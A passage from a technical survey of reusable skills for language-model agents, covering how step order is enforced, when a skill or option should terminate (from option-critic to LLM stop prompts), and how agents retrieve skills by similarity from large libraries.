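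In the recorded runs with one of the models, MetaSkill broke none of the 282 ordering rules, which confirms that the software does not start a skill before its turn. Shu and colleagues do not report how often agents broke the order when they managed the plan themselves, so it is unclear how much the software could improve ordering. Using a fresh context window for a skill may also lose details that the agent noticed during an earlier skill but did not write down.

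#### The Agent Instruction Protocol

Blumenfeld and Webber formalise the inside of a skill. Their compiler is itself a skill, which tells a language model how to convert prose into a graph. One of their examples is a skill for finding planets around other stars. The original described six stages, such as loading the data and searching for a repeating signal, and contained no code. The compiled version includes these steps:

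1. Load and inspect the data, then output its location, its columns and the value that marks good measurements.
2. Choose one of three search methods. This step stays in prose because it requires judgement.
3. Run a prepared script that takes the data from the first step and looks for a planet.
4. Run another script that checks the candidate.

Each step declares its inputs and outputs, so a program can find a missing field or a mismatched type before any agent uses the skill.

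Claude Opus 4.7 compiled human-written skills for 27 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task five times with the original skill and five times with the compiled one. Compiling raised the mean reward from 0.60 to 0.71 and the pass rate from 53% to 67%. The compiled skills did better on 12 tasks, did worse on 2, and tied on 13. On the planet task, the mean reward rose from 0.60 to 1.00. The overall difference across the 27 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), although only one model attempted the tasks.

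The gain may come from the scripts rather than the graph. A stronger model had written and checked much of the code in advance, so Sonnet did not have to write it again on every attempt. The agent reads the graph as text and can skip a step as easily as it could in prose. Blumenfeld and Webber acknowledge that they have not separated the two effects. They propose keeping the scripts and turning the graph back into prose, which would show how much the graph contributes.

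Prepared scripts also make mistakes consistent. In an early version of a skill for writing job offers, a script looked for a field called RELOCATION when the real name was RELOCATION_PACKAGE, and all five attempts failed. An agent that wrote its own code each time might have got some of them right. But the error was easy to find because it was in one script, and all five attempts succeeded after the compiler was corrected.

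### The price of enforcing every step

Some systems enforce the order of steps inside a skill. *SIGIL* compiles the skill into a program that runs the required steps and calls a language model where a step requires interpretation. Measured adherence rose to 100% with all four models. *HEXIS* (2026) uses a finite-state machine (a set of stages with explicit rules for moving between them) and puts the relevant part of the skill's text in the prompt for each stage. Srivastava and colleagues keep the plan in ordinary English but add a few keywords. For FORALL, software repeats an instruction for each item on a list, so the model cannot stop halfway. For IF, a model judges whether the condition is true, and software takes the corresponding branch.

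High adherence to a compiled program is partly guaranteed by construction. It does not show that the compiler translated the original skill correctly, because a mistranslated step will also run every time.

*One Step at a Time* measured what an agent loses when it cannot look ahead, using software that gives it one step of the procedure at a time instead of the whole text. The share of attempts that reached a correct answer without properly following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. However, capable models became slightly less accurate overall. In branching procedures, where an early choice depends on what comes later, the agents produced fewer answers that were both correct and properly checked.

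Many skills have no fixed order of steps to enforce, so *SkillSmith* (2026) sorts skills by type before compiling them. It turns numbered procedures into graphs and converts collections of scripts into a menu of commands. It leaves style guides and background knowledge as text for the agent to look up.

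## Termination conditions: when a skill ends

While a skill is active, the agent has to decide after every action whether to continue it. Stopping too early leaves the job half done, and stopping too late wastes steps on instructions that no longer fit the situation.

### Five kinds of ending

A skill can end for several reasons. The table uses the skill "empty the mailbox" as an example.

| Kind of ending | In the mailbox game | What the agent has to know |
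|---|---|---|
| Success | The mailbox is open and empty | The current state |
| Failure | A second attempt to open the mailbox has failed | How many attempts it has made |
| Timeout | The skill has run for 20 commands | How long the skill has been running |
| Loss of applicability | The player is no longer beside the mailbox | The current state |
| Interruption | A thief arrives, and running away is now worth more than the leaflet | The value of the alternatives |

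An agent can interrupt a skill even when it is going well, so deciding whether to interrupt requires comparing the skill with its alternatives. The agent can detect the other endings by looking at the current skill alone.

An option's termination condition, β, gives the probability that the option will end, but not the reason. When it ends, the agent chooses its next option from the current state, which may not show why the last one ended. For example, if the state shows only a closed mailbox, the agent may restart a skill that has just failed twice. If software can predict that a skill will fail, it is better to keep the skill from starting. Wix's gate uses its skills' exit conditions in this way.

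### Interrupting an option for something better

The theorem about semi-Markov decision processes covers agents that run every option to its end. Sutton and colleagues point out that this commitment is unnecessary. An agent that knows its option values can check them at every step and compare two numbers:

- Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option o in state s.
- V(s) = Σ μ(q | s) Q(s, q), the value of choosing again. This is the average value of the options q that the policy over options, μ, might pick.

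The agent should interrupt the option if V(s), the value of choosing again in state s, is higher than the value of continuing. Suppose continuing is worth 0.6, and an agent that chose again would be equally likely to pick an option worth 0.9 or one worth 0.5. Choosing again is then worth 0.7, so the agent should interrupt.

A Markov option behaves the same in a state whether it has just started there or has been running for a while, so Q(s, o) can serve as the value of continuing. For a semi-Markov option, such as one with a timeout, the agent needs the value of continuing given the option's history since it started.

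Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent using this rule does at least as well from every state as one that follows the same policy without interrupting, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of reaching an interruption. The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and then returns to the old policy. Nothing changes until the agent interrupts, which it does only when choosing again has a higher value than continuing, so its expected return can only rise. The same reasoning applies to every later option. The result requires correct values, because an agent that underestimates its current option may abandon a good one.

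In one demonstration, an agent crosses an open area in steps of 0.01 units. Each of its seven options walks straight to a particular landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. The best possible route takes 425 steps, while the best route from landmark to landmark takes 600. When the agent can interrupt its options, it cuts the corners of that landmark route and needs 474 steps, which removes almost three quarters of the excess. Checking the options' values at each step takes far less computation than calculating them.

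In another demonstration, an agent has to move a weight along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the weight to a stop at position 1, and the other takes it to position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. If the agent runs both options to the end, it has to brake almost to a halt halfway and takes more than 200 steps, compared with 121 if it interrupts the first option.

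An agent could choose again after every step, always taking the option with the highest value. Sutton and colleagues note that long options would still be useful, because planning with them may find good values much faster than planning with primitive actions.

### Option-critic and its drift to one-step options

In these demonstrations, people wrote the options and the agent only ended them early. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced *option-critic*, which learns both the options' policies and their termination conditions from reward. In a grid of four rooms, agents with more options reached the goal faster, which seemed to show that actions lasting several steps help.

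Option-critic uses a gradual version of the interruption rule, adjusting β according to the option's *advantage*, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s). It lowers β in states where the advantage is positive, meaning that continuing is better than choosing again, and raises β where the advantage is negative.

If the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the value of that option, and no option's advantage can be above 0. The updates can then raise β but never lower it. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) describes how options can come to terminate at nearly every step. In the paper's own four-rooms tests, standard option-critic's options lasted 1.46 steps on average. Each episode had about 17 endings but only about 7 changes of option, so more than half the time the agent picked the option it had just ended.

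This drift towards shorter options is expected when an agent is trained to maximise reward. A long option restricts when the agent may choose, and an agent with accurate value estimates loses no reward by choosing more often. The main reason to choose less often is to save computation, which is usually not counted in the reward.

In 2018, Harb and three colleagues added a *deliberation cost*, η, a penalty the agent incurs whenever an option ends. The agent then learns to end an option only if choosing again is better by more than η. Suppose continuing is worth 0.800 and choosing again is worth 0.805. Without the penalty, the agent ends the option to gain 0.005, but with η = 0.01 it continues.

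The right cost depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 100, the gain in this example becomes 0.5, and a cost of 0.01 no longer prevents the switch. In 2025, Leal, Melchiades and Ramos proposed a flexible cost that falls towards zero as an option lasts longer, so it mostly penalizes short options. Ammoura and colleagues object that an option's duration does not show whether it is still the right choice.

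### Does learned termination improve performance?

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) examines whether learned termination explains option-critic's results. It proves that a termination rule trained to maximise return is not a reliable source of gains.

Their first result concerns an agent that uses the same values to choose options and to end them. Under the rule they analyse, the agent continues an option only if it is worth more than choosing again. Choosing again gives the best available option, and no option can be worth more than that, so every option ends after one step. Continuing when the two are tied, as Sutton and colleagues do, would make little difference, because the agent would keep an option only when choosing again would give an equally good one.

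The termination test can prevent the agent from exploring. Suppose the agent has tried option B only once, with bad luck, and now thinks option A is better. A good exploration method adds a bonus to rarely tried options, so it would pick B next. But the termination test ignores the bonus and keeps A running, so the agent never chooses B. If B is actually better, the agent loses reward at every step.

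Liu and Jing measure this loss as *regret*, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. In their worst case, regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64 with the return-maximising rule, but at most 64 ln T + 2.1 if every option ends after one step. After a million steps, regret is at least 15,600 with the rule and at most 890 with one-step options. They also describe a case in which the rule helps, because the option it keeps the agent from trying really is worse.

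They then trained agents in a four-room grid with 104 cells and compared learned termination with ending every option after one step. The table gives the change in steps to the goal, so a negative number means that agents with learned termination took fewer steps.

| Version of the grid | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | −23.8% | +0.7% | +11.1% |
| Random slips, probability 1/3 | −11.6% | −0.9% | +29.9% |
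| Random slips, probability 1/2 | −18.8% | +4.8% | +37.0% |
| Random jumps across the grid, probability 1/3 | −20.0% | +1.8% | +29.9% |
| Random jumps across the grid, probability 1/2 | −14.6% | +5.0% | +20.6% |

Learned termination helped in all five versions of the task with two options and hurt in all five with eight. Liu and Jing argue that an agent with more options has more to explore, so blocking exploration does more harm. In two continuous versions of the task, where the agents used neural networks, learned termination had no consistent effect and results varied widely between runs.

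These percentages come from the last 100 episodes of training, when the agents were still exploring. Liu and Jing also tested finished agents with learning switched off, in a version of the task where every move cost one point. The average number of steps to the goal was almost the same for both kinds of agent:

| | 1 option | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned termination | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
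| Every option ends after one step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |

More options helped a lot even when none lasted longer than a step, so the improvement cannot come from long actions. Liu and Jing trace it to a learning fault. In many cells, an option's policy keeps the first action that looked good and never changes. Extra options leave this fault in place but lower the chance that all the options are stuck in the same cell from 59% to 4%. When they made an agent with a single option explore more in the second half of training, its average route fell from 306.7 steps to 55.4.

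These results apply to termination conditions learned from reward, not to the hand-written hallway options, which sped up planning because each one crossed a whole room.

### A cost based on the next-best option

Ammoura and colleagues propose a different deliberation cost. They do not discuss Liu and Jing's result, but they start from the same drift to one-step options. Their cost is the amount by which the current option beats its best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good:

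C(s, o) = max(0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)), where o′ ranges over the other options.

If the current option is worth 0.9 and the best alternative 0.6, the penalty for ending the option is 0.3. If the current option's value then falls to 0.5, the penalty is zero. The agent cannot learn this penalty by maximising its return, because any penalty lowers the return and the best one would always be zero. Ammoura and colleagues instead train the penalty separately to match the difference in value.

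The experiment compared five methods in four rooms, with four options and ten training runs per method. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Average duration of an option |
|---|---|---|
| Standard option-critic | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost of 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Flexible cost | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 |
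| Opportunity cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 |

The flexible cost produced by far the longest options but also the longest routes, so longer options are not useful in themselves. The opportunity cost produced the shortest routes, although its options lasted only three steps on average. Its routes were shorter than those of standard option-critic by about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive for ten runs.

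It is less clear why the new cost helps. If the agent had exact values and did not explore, the cost would not change its route, because after ending its best option it would immediately pick an equally good one. The cost must therefore help by affecting exploration, errors in the values, or learning. The experiment did not include an agent that ends every option after one step, which would have been a useful comparison.

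Ammoura and colleagues also tested the method in Pinball, where an agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 episodes, they moved the goal. In the next ten episodes, the agent with the opportunity cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the flexible cost. They explain that the old options lost value when the goal moved, so the cost of abandoning them fell. However, the standard deviations were between 27 and 38 percentage points. The fixed cost was also only 0.02, while the reward for reaching the goal was 10,000. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, it would have had hardly any effect.

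### Skill-Pro's stop prompt

Mi and colleagues use a language model to decide when a skill ends. After each action, their software gives the model the current state and the skill's name, activation condition and termination condition. They prompt the model to answer "done" if the termination condition is met or the activation condition no longer holds, and "continue" otherwise.

The model must answer in a single line without an explanation, so the software can record that the skill has ended but not whether it succeeded or stopped applying. The prompt also leaves out the execution procedure, so the model can't check whether any steps remain. Because the agent needs this answer after every action, keeping a skill active does not save a model call. If the selector is a simple similarity search, checking whether to stop may take more compute than selecting a skill again.

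The activation check can override the termination condition. One version of the Mastermind skill StrategicPlanning activates "at the very beginning of the game (Turn 1)", when there is no feedback yet. It originally ended once the agent had made a valid guess and received feedback. In a recorded game, the agent kept repeating earlier guesses, which the rules forbid, and did not find the code before the game ended.

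A model that reviewed the game suggested changing the termination condition. The skill should continue after the first feedback until the agent had set up a record of its guesses and a rule against repeating them. The review did not suggest any change to the activation condition. The table shows what the stop prompt requires after the first guess and its feedback:

| Version of the skill | Termination condition met? | Activation condition still true? | Required answer |
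|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | Done |
| Revised, with the record set up | Yes | No | Done |
| Revised, without the record | No | No | Done |

The skill ends as soon as turn 2 begins, regardless of its termination condition. The revision was meant to change the outcome in the third row, but the activation check cancels its effect there. This follows from the wording of the prompt, but Mi and colleagues do not show the model's actual stop decisions, and a model might apply the check less strictly.

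An agent can't repeat a guess until its second guess, and by then this skill is no longer active. The skill could still help by leaving a record for later turns, but a rule for checking every guess belongs in a skill that stays active for the rest of the game.

### Continuing only where a skill could start

Under the activation check, a skill must end when its activation condition becomes false. This resembles Sutton and colleagues' convention that an option may continue only in states where it could also start, which means that it must end when the agent leaves its initiation set.

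The convention works well for the hallway options because each one can start anywhere in its room, so the agent can cross the whole room without leaving the initiation set. "Turn 1", by contrast, stops being true after the agent's first valid guess. Under the same convention, an option with this initiation set would also last only one step.

People who write activation conditions are usually thinking about when a skill should begin, so they may easily describe a moment instead of a range of situations. There are several ways to fix this:

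- Write an activation condition that stays true until the job is done, such as "the game has no record of past guesses yet". The selector could then also start the skill in the middle of a game, which would do no harm here.
- Give the skill a separate condition for continuing.
- Remove the activation check and list the situations that should end the skill in its termination condition. The author then has to anticipate them.

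Sutton and colleagues suggest the convention only for Markov options. If a skill stops after a second failed attempt, the decision to stop depends on its history, so an activation condition that uses only the current state may not be enough to decide whether the skill should continue.

### HiPER: learning to keep or switch

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to decide for itself when to stop pursuing a subgoal. At each turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, its current subgoal, and an action. It copies the previous subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. For the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", the subgoals might be to find the cup, clean it and put it away. These subgoals are not stored skills, so *HiPER* shows how an agent can learn when to stop but not how it might reuse a library of skills.

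The training signal for this decision is close to the 1999 interruption rule. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of choosing a new subgoal and the value of continuing with the old one. The difference between them, δ, is the gain from switching. If β is the probability that the model writes SWITCH, the signal is:

(q − β) × δ, where q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it did not.

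Suppose β, the probability of switching subgoals, is 0.2 and switching would gain 0.3. If the model switches, the signal is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which makes switching more likely. If it keeps its subgoal, the signal is −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06, which makes keeping less likely and therefore also makes switching more likely.

During training on ALFWorld, a set of household text games, the model switched subgoals more often at first and then settled down. Peng and colleagues report that it did not end up switching at every turn, even though training included no deliberation cost, a penalty for switching. One likely reason is that the value of switching is an average over the new subgoals the model might write, many of which could be worse than the current one. Keeping a subgoal can therefore be better than choosing again, which could not happen if the model always picked the best option. Training also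 penalised the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, which may have limited drift.

A version with 7 billion parameters completed 97.4% of the household tasks, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. To see how much came from the output format, the researchers gave the same format to other training methods, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Usual format | Format with KEEP or SWITCH |
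|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO, a standard method | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO, the best earlier method | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

Asking the small model whether to keep or switch made it perform worse before training, so the prompt format is not enough by itself. The format did help when the model was trained with either PPO or GiGPO. HiPER scores 4.2 points higher than GiGPO with the format, but that gain comes from its whole training method, including how it rewards subgoals and actions, so it does not measure the benefit of learning when to switch alone.

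### HiSkill: a different next step after failure

*HiSkill* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the reason a skill ended to decide what happens next. It builds a graph of skills from an agent's past attempts. Each skill is an ordered list of action templates, such as "take {object} from {place}". While the agent works, the software records facts such as what the agent is holding, where it is and what it has done.

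The agent changes skills in two situations:

- When the skill is finished, a language model picks the next one from skills that followed it, or appeared alongside it, in successful attempts.
- When the agent is stuck or keeps failing, the model picks from skills that the graph links to recovery from that problem.

Some recovery links in the graph come from failed attempts. If an agent repeated an action without effect and then tried something different, the graph records the new action as a possible recovery from the old one. This is weak evidence, because the attempt still failed.

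HiSkill can also repair a lost or missing condition without ending the skill. If a skill needs an open container and the container is closed, the agent can insert a supporting action to open it and then continue. In the same situation, Skill-Pro's activation check would end a skill whose activation condition required an open container.

Hao and colleagues tested the system on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Removing both the recovery links and the supporting actions lowered success rates by between 2.2 and 6.4 percentage points:

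| Tasks | Full HiSkill | Without recovery links and supporting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Household, familiar settings | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Household, new settings | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Online shopping | 67.6% | 63.8% |
| Science, familiar settings | 84.0% | 78.4% |
| Science, new settings | 81.0% | 74.9% |

The researchers removed both features together, so the results do not show how much of the loss comes from recovery after failure. The prompt for changing skills refers to an agent that "is stuck or repeatedly fails" but does not specify how many failures count. Because the agent changes skills only when it has finished one, is stuck or repeatedly fails, it cannot interrupt a working skill to do something better.

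### What happens to a finished skill's text

The Agent Skills format has no field for a stopping rule. Once an agent reads a SKILL.md file, the instructions stay in its context window, and ending the skill does not by itself remove them. "Ending" means only that the model stops following them. An agent that has read a skill requiring dates with the year first may later use that format in an unrelated letter. Finished skills also take up space, so ten of them at the recommended limit of 5,000 tokens each occupy 50,000 tokens.

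In Skill-Pro, the software includes the active skill in each prompt until the skill ends. The skill's effects, such as earlier guesses and their feedback, may remain in the state afterward. Stopping too early is more serious in Skill-Pro than with a SKILL.md file, which the agent can still read for the remaining steps. A Skill-Pro agent loses those steps unless the selector picks the same skill again.

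MetaSkill removes even more, because each skill starts in a fresh context window with only the text and files that earlier skills passed on.

HiSkill's prompts contain the current observation, the record of facts, the active skill and a few candidates for the next step, instead of a growing transcript. HiSkill used about 6,500 tokens per household task in familiar settings, compared with about 27,300 for ReAct, a common agent design without stored skills. Much of this reduction probably comes from replacing the transcript with a short record, so the comparison doesn't measure how much unloading skills reduces token use.

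An agent may also lose a skill's text without deciding that the skill has ended, if its software shortens a long transcript. Unloading is therefore safest when the software separately records which skill is active and can reload its text.

For a SKILL.md file, the practical remedy is to write the different endings into the instructions. The mailbox skill in the first section covered success and failure. A fuller version might read:

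> Stop and report success when the container is empty. Stop and report failure if a second attempt to open it fails, or after 20 commands. Stop if you are no longer beside the container. Do not stop just because the container is now open.

The last sentence prevents the model from treating the word "closed" in the description as a condition for continuing. The model still has to count its own commands and apply all these rules correctly, unless the surrounding software does so.

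## Choosing a skill by similarity

When a skill ends, the agent needs a way to pick the next one. The simplest selector compares the current state with the activation condition of every skill in the library and takes the best match. Mi and colleagues write this rule as:

ω = argmax Sim(s, I_ω)

Here s is the current state, I_ω is the activation condition of skill ω, and Sim is a score that rises as two texts become more alike. Argmax selects the skill with the highest score. The rule always returns a skill, even if the best match is poor, so an agent that should sometimes use none also needs a threshold or a separate test.

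### A library of five skills

Suppose an agent in a household text game has to "put a cold tomato on the countertop". The kitchen has a fridge but no freezer. The agent's library, invented for this example, contains five skills:

| Skill | Description |
|---|---|
| pick-up | Takes an object that is in view. Use when your hands are free. |
| cool | Lowers an object's temperature in the fridge. Use when you are holding the object. |
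| chill | Makes food cold in the freezer. Use for anything edible. |
| heat | Raises an object's temperature in the microwave. Use when you are holding the object. |
| slice | Cuts a tomato with a knife. Use when a recipe needs slices. |

Once it has found the tomato, the agent needs pick-up and then cool.

### Ways to compute similarity

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings, which are lists of numbers called vectors, point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Two vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

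Real vectors are longer; the search system in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) uses 384 numbers per text. The software embeds each skill once, when someone adds it to the library. After that, it only has to embed the query and do some arithmetic for each choice. With 100,000 skills, that takes about 38 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

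Keyword scoring needs no model. BM25, the usual formula, gives a description points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words and corrections for repetition and length. A simplified version gives ln(N/n) points per shared word, where N is the number of skills and n is the number of descriptions containing the word. In the example, "cold" appears only in chill and "tomato" only in slice, so each scores ln 5, or about 1.6. The right skill, cool, scores 0 because its author wrote "lowers an object's temperature" instead of "makes cold".

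Zhou and colleagues recommend embeddings when people word the same task in many different ways, and keywords when errors come from mismatched symbols, such as exact names. The difference was often small in the tests reported in *Imagine Before Acting* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Keyword search with BM25 returned about 49% of the needed skills in its top five results on each of three benchmarks, while a small general-purpose embedding model returned 53%, 59% and 49%.

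Many systems mix the two. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) uses *reciprocal rank fusion*, which ignores the scores and adds up ranks:

score = 0.5/(60 + rank by embedding) + 0.5/(60 + rank by keyword)

Suppose the embeddings rank the five skills as cool, chill, slice, heat and pick-up, and the keyword search returns only chill and slice, in that order. Chill scores 0.5/62 + 0.5/61, or about 0.0163, and slice about 0.0160. Cool, the right skill, is on only one list and scores 0.0082, so mixing moves it from first place to third, though it would still make a shortlist of three. This fits the results in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, where mixing brought more of the relevant skills into the top ten but did not consistently put the best one first.

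Having a language model judge the matches takes the most computation. A model can work out that chill is useless in a kitchen without a freezer. But it has to read every skill's activation condition each time it chooses, which takes 100,000 tokens for 1,000 skills at 100 tokens each. Developers therefore usually give the model a shortlist from a faster search, and this combination was the strongest overall in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*. MS-Agent's documentation describes an implementation in which a model first decides whether the request needs a skill. The software then searches by embedding and by keyword, and a model removes irrelevant results. By default, it considers at most ten candidates.

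### Which texts to compare

The "current state" in the rule could mean any of several texts, and each would lead the example agent to a different skill. The original task mentions a cold tomato but not that the agent must first pick it up. The latest observation might be "On the table you see a knife and a tomato", which is closest to slice and doesn't mention cold. The whole history includes the task and the observation, along with every room and cupboard the agent has visited. An embedding compresses all of that into the same 384 numbers, and small embedding models often ignore everything after the first few hundred tokens.

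Another solution is for the agent to write the query itself, for example "take an object I can see". *SkillBrowser* (2026) works this way. So does *Skill-Venus* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, which lets an agent search again whenever it needs another skill. *Skill-Venus* recorded agents' searches for skills during nearly 100,000 tasks, then trained an embedding model on 156,000 pairs of a query and a skill that had moved the task forward. The average task score of three agents was 6.3% higher with the trained model than with the same model before this training, and they made 26.4% fewer searches. The agents searched during the task with both models, so the comparison doesn't show how much doing so improves on a single search at the start.

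Developers must also decide which part of a skill to index. *SkillBrowser* indexes the instructions along with usage conditions and sample queries. The system in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* indexes only names and descriptions, because a related project found that adding the full text of its 690 skills made the results worse. That project's embedding model handles only short texts, so the finding may not apply to models that can process a whole skill.

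### Where similarity goes wrong

The five skills show three common failures:

- *Near-duplicates.* Cool and chill are both about making things cold. The difference that matters here, a fridge or a freezer, is one word in each description and has little effect on the score.
- *A topical match that does not help.* Slice is about tomatoes, but this task needs a whole one.
- *A missing prerequisite.* Pick-up has nothing in common with the request, so it comes last under every scoring method, although cool cannot start without it.

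Better descriptions help with the first failure. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, suggests replacing phrases like "process data" with specific ones like "compute rolling 7-day average". Records of past results can lower the ranking of skills like slice. Rewording the description of pick-up would not help much, because it is already accurate. To find pick-up, the selector needs information that cool depends on it or that the task involves holding something.

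### Letting the model pick from a list

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex don't need a separate selector, because the model reads the descriptions of all installed skills and opens one itself. It has the task, the history and all the alternatives in context together, so it can in principle avoid all three failures. When only five skills are installed, this is the best method.

Choosing a skill becomes harder as the list grows. According to *Skill-Venus*, the SkillsMP platform went from 1,727 skills to over 4.1 million in about a year. Their descriptions would take up roughly 400 million tokens, so an agent has to search such a collection first. Even when the list fits in the context window, an agent can fail to start a skill when it should, as happened in tests by Han and colleagues. The few wrong skills chosen in those tests mainly had broad descriptions, such as one for software architecture.

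### How accuracy changes with library size

Li measured this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, and up to 200 synthetic skills for jobs such as arithmetic and translation. Each model saw the whole list and had to name the right skill for a task. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

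accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. The formula gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. This is more a steady decline than a sudden drop, although Li calls it a "phase transition".

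The synthetic skills probably exaggerate the problem. Li wrote five for each of 40 categories, so a model that always found the right category but could not tell its five skills apart would also score 20%. In another of Li's experiments, both models were always right with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy was 18 to 30% lower when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them.

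GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o chose skills from large libraries more accurately when they first picked a group of similar skills and then one skill from that group. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's rose from about 63% to 72%. However, some groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", so some of the mistakes might have been harmless in practice.

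*SkillCoach* (2026) tested newer models on real skills. The models could list, search and read skill files, and had to name the ones a task needed. The score is F1, which is twice the number of correct choices divided by the number of skills chosen plus the number needed. A model that needs two skills and picks one of them plus a wrong one scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The researchers then added skills that the task did not need:

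| Model | Extra skills at which F1 had fallen by 0.1 for good | F1 with 50 unrelated extras | F1 with 50 very similar extras | F1 in a very large library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 195 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.46 (50,000 extras) |
| GPT-5.5 | about 55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.33 (50,000 extras) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 27 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.15 (6,416 extras) |

With 50,000 extra skills, GPT-5.5 found none of the needed skills in 60% of cases, and Opus 4.7 found none in 40%. The failure rates for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, which suggests very few test tasks, so the exact sizes in the second column mean little. The evidence that similar skills cause harm is more convincing, because the effect was large for all three models and agrees with Li's result. Fifty similar skills reduced GPT-5.5's performance more than 50 unrelated ones did, so a library's size alone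 is a poor guide to how hard it is to search.

### SkillDAG: telling the model how skills are related

Bai, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDAG*, address the missing prerequisite by recording how skills are related. Their graph has five kinds of link. The examples apply them to the kitchen library:

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | One skill needs the other first | Cool depends on pick-up |
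| Similar to | Either will do, so load only one | Cool and chill, in a kitchen with both appliances |
| Specialises | Prefer the narrower skill where it applies | Slice, compared with a general skill for cutting food |
| Composes with | The two work better together | Slice and heat, for a recipe with warm slices |
| Conflicts with | Loading both does harm | Cool and heat, for the same tomato |

To build the graph, the software embeds two texts for each skill, a description of what it does and a one-sentence summary of what it requires. A language model writes the summary after generating a few tasks that would use the skill. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a cooling skill requires an object in hand. The summary of that requirement resembles the description of a pick-up skill, even though the two skills' descriptions have little in common. A small model then labels each promising pair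 with one of the first four links or none.

Conflicts come only from experience. An agent that runs into a conflict can add a link, and can change or delete existing links. The software rejects circular prerequisites and keeps a log so mistakes can be undone.

When the agent searches, it gets three separate lists: the five closest matches by cosine similarity, the skills up to two links away from them, and any conflicts. A search for "make a tomato cold" could return cool as a match, pick-up as its prerequisite and heat as a conflict. The agent decides which skills to load.

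Bai and colleagues compared SkillDAG with three alternatives, including Graph of Skills, an earlier system that also uses links but chooses the skills for the agent. The table shows success rates on 140 household games from ALFWorld and average rewards on SkillsBench, a set of 87 programming tasks:

| Method | ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.7 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.2-Codex | SkillsBench, MiniMax-M2.7 | SkillsBench, GPT-5.2-Codex |
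|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skills in the prompt | 47.1% | 89.3% | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Closest matches by embedding | 50.7% | 92.9% | 10.4% | 21.5% |
| Graph of Skills | 52.9% | 93.6% | 18.7% | 34.4% |
| SkillDAG | 67.1% | 93.6% | 27.3% | 36.8% |

Little of this lead comes from the links themselves. With MiniMax-M2.7, SkillDAG won 94 of the 140 household games and Graph of Skills won 74. A version of SkillDAG without links, which showed the agent only the closest matches, won 87. Adding the links raised this to 89, and letting the agent edit them raised it to 94. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from letting the agent decide when to search and what to search for, as in *Skill-Venus*. The drawback is that SkillDAG used 2.4 times as many input tokens as Graph of Skills.

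Choosing better skills would also not have prevented most of the remaining failures. In 32 of the 46 lost games, the agent kept repeating actions that had no effect, often because the object was somewhere else. It tended to respond by searching for more skills instead of going there.

As the SkillsBench library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, the share of searches with a right skill in the top five fell only from 78.2% to 74.7%. *SkillZip* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested SkillDAG on libraries of up to 100,000 skills. Between 200 and 100,000 skills, the share of searches with the right skill in first place fell from 72.1% to 41.8%. The share that returned a related but wrong skill rose from 8.5% to 48.2%, and links cannot help much when the search starts from the wrong skill.

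### Inferring the capability before searching

Liu, Yang and colleagues start from the observation that requests and skills describe different things. A request names a goal, such as a report on some legal documents, while the skill it needs may be about extracting text from PDFs. Their system, SkillDreamer, has a language model bridge this gap before the search:

1. The model lists up to five capabilities that the task requires, along with key terms from the request.
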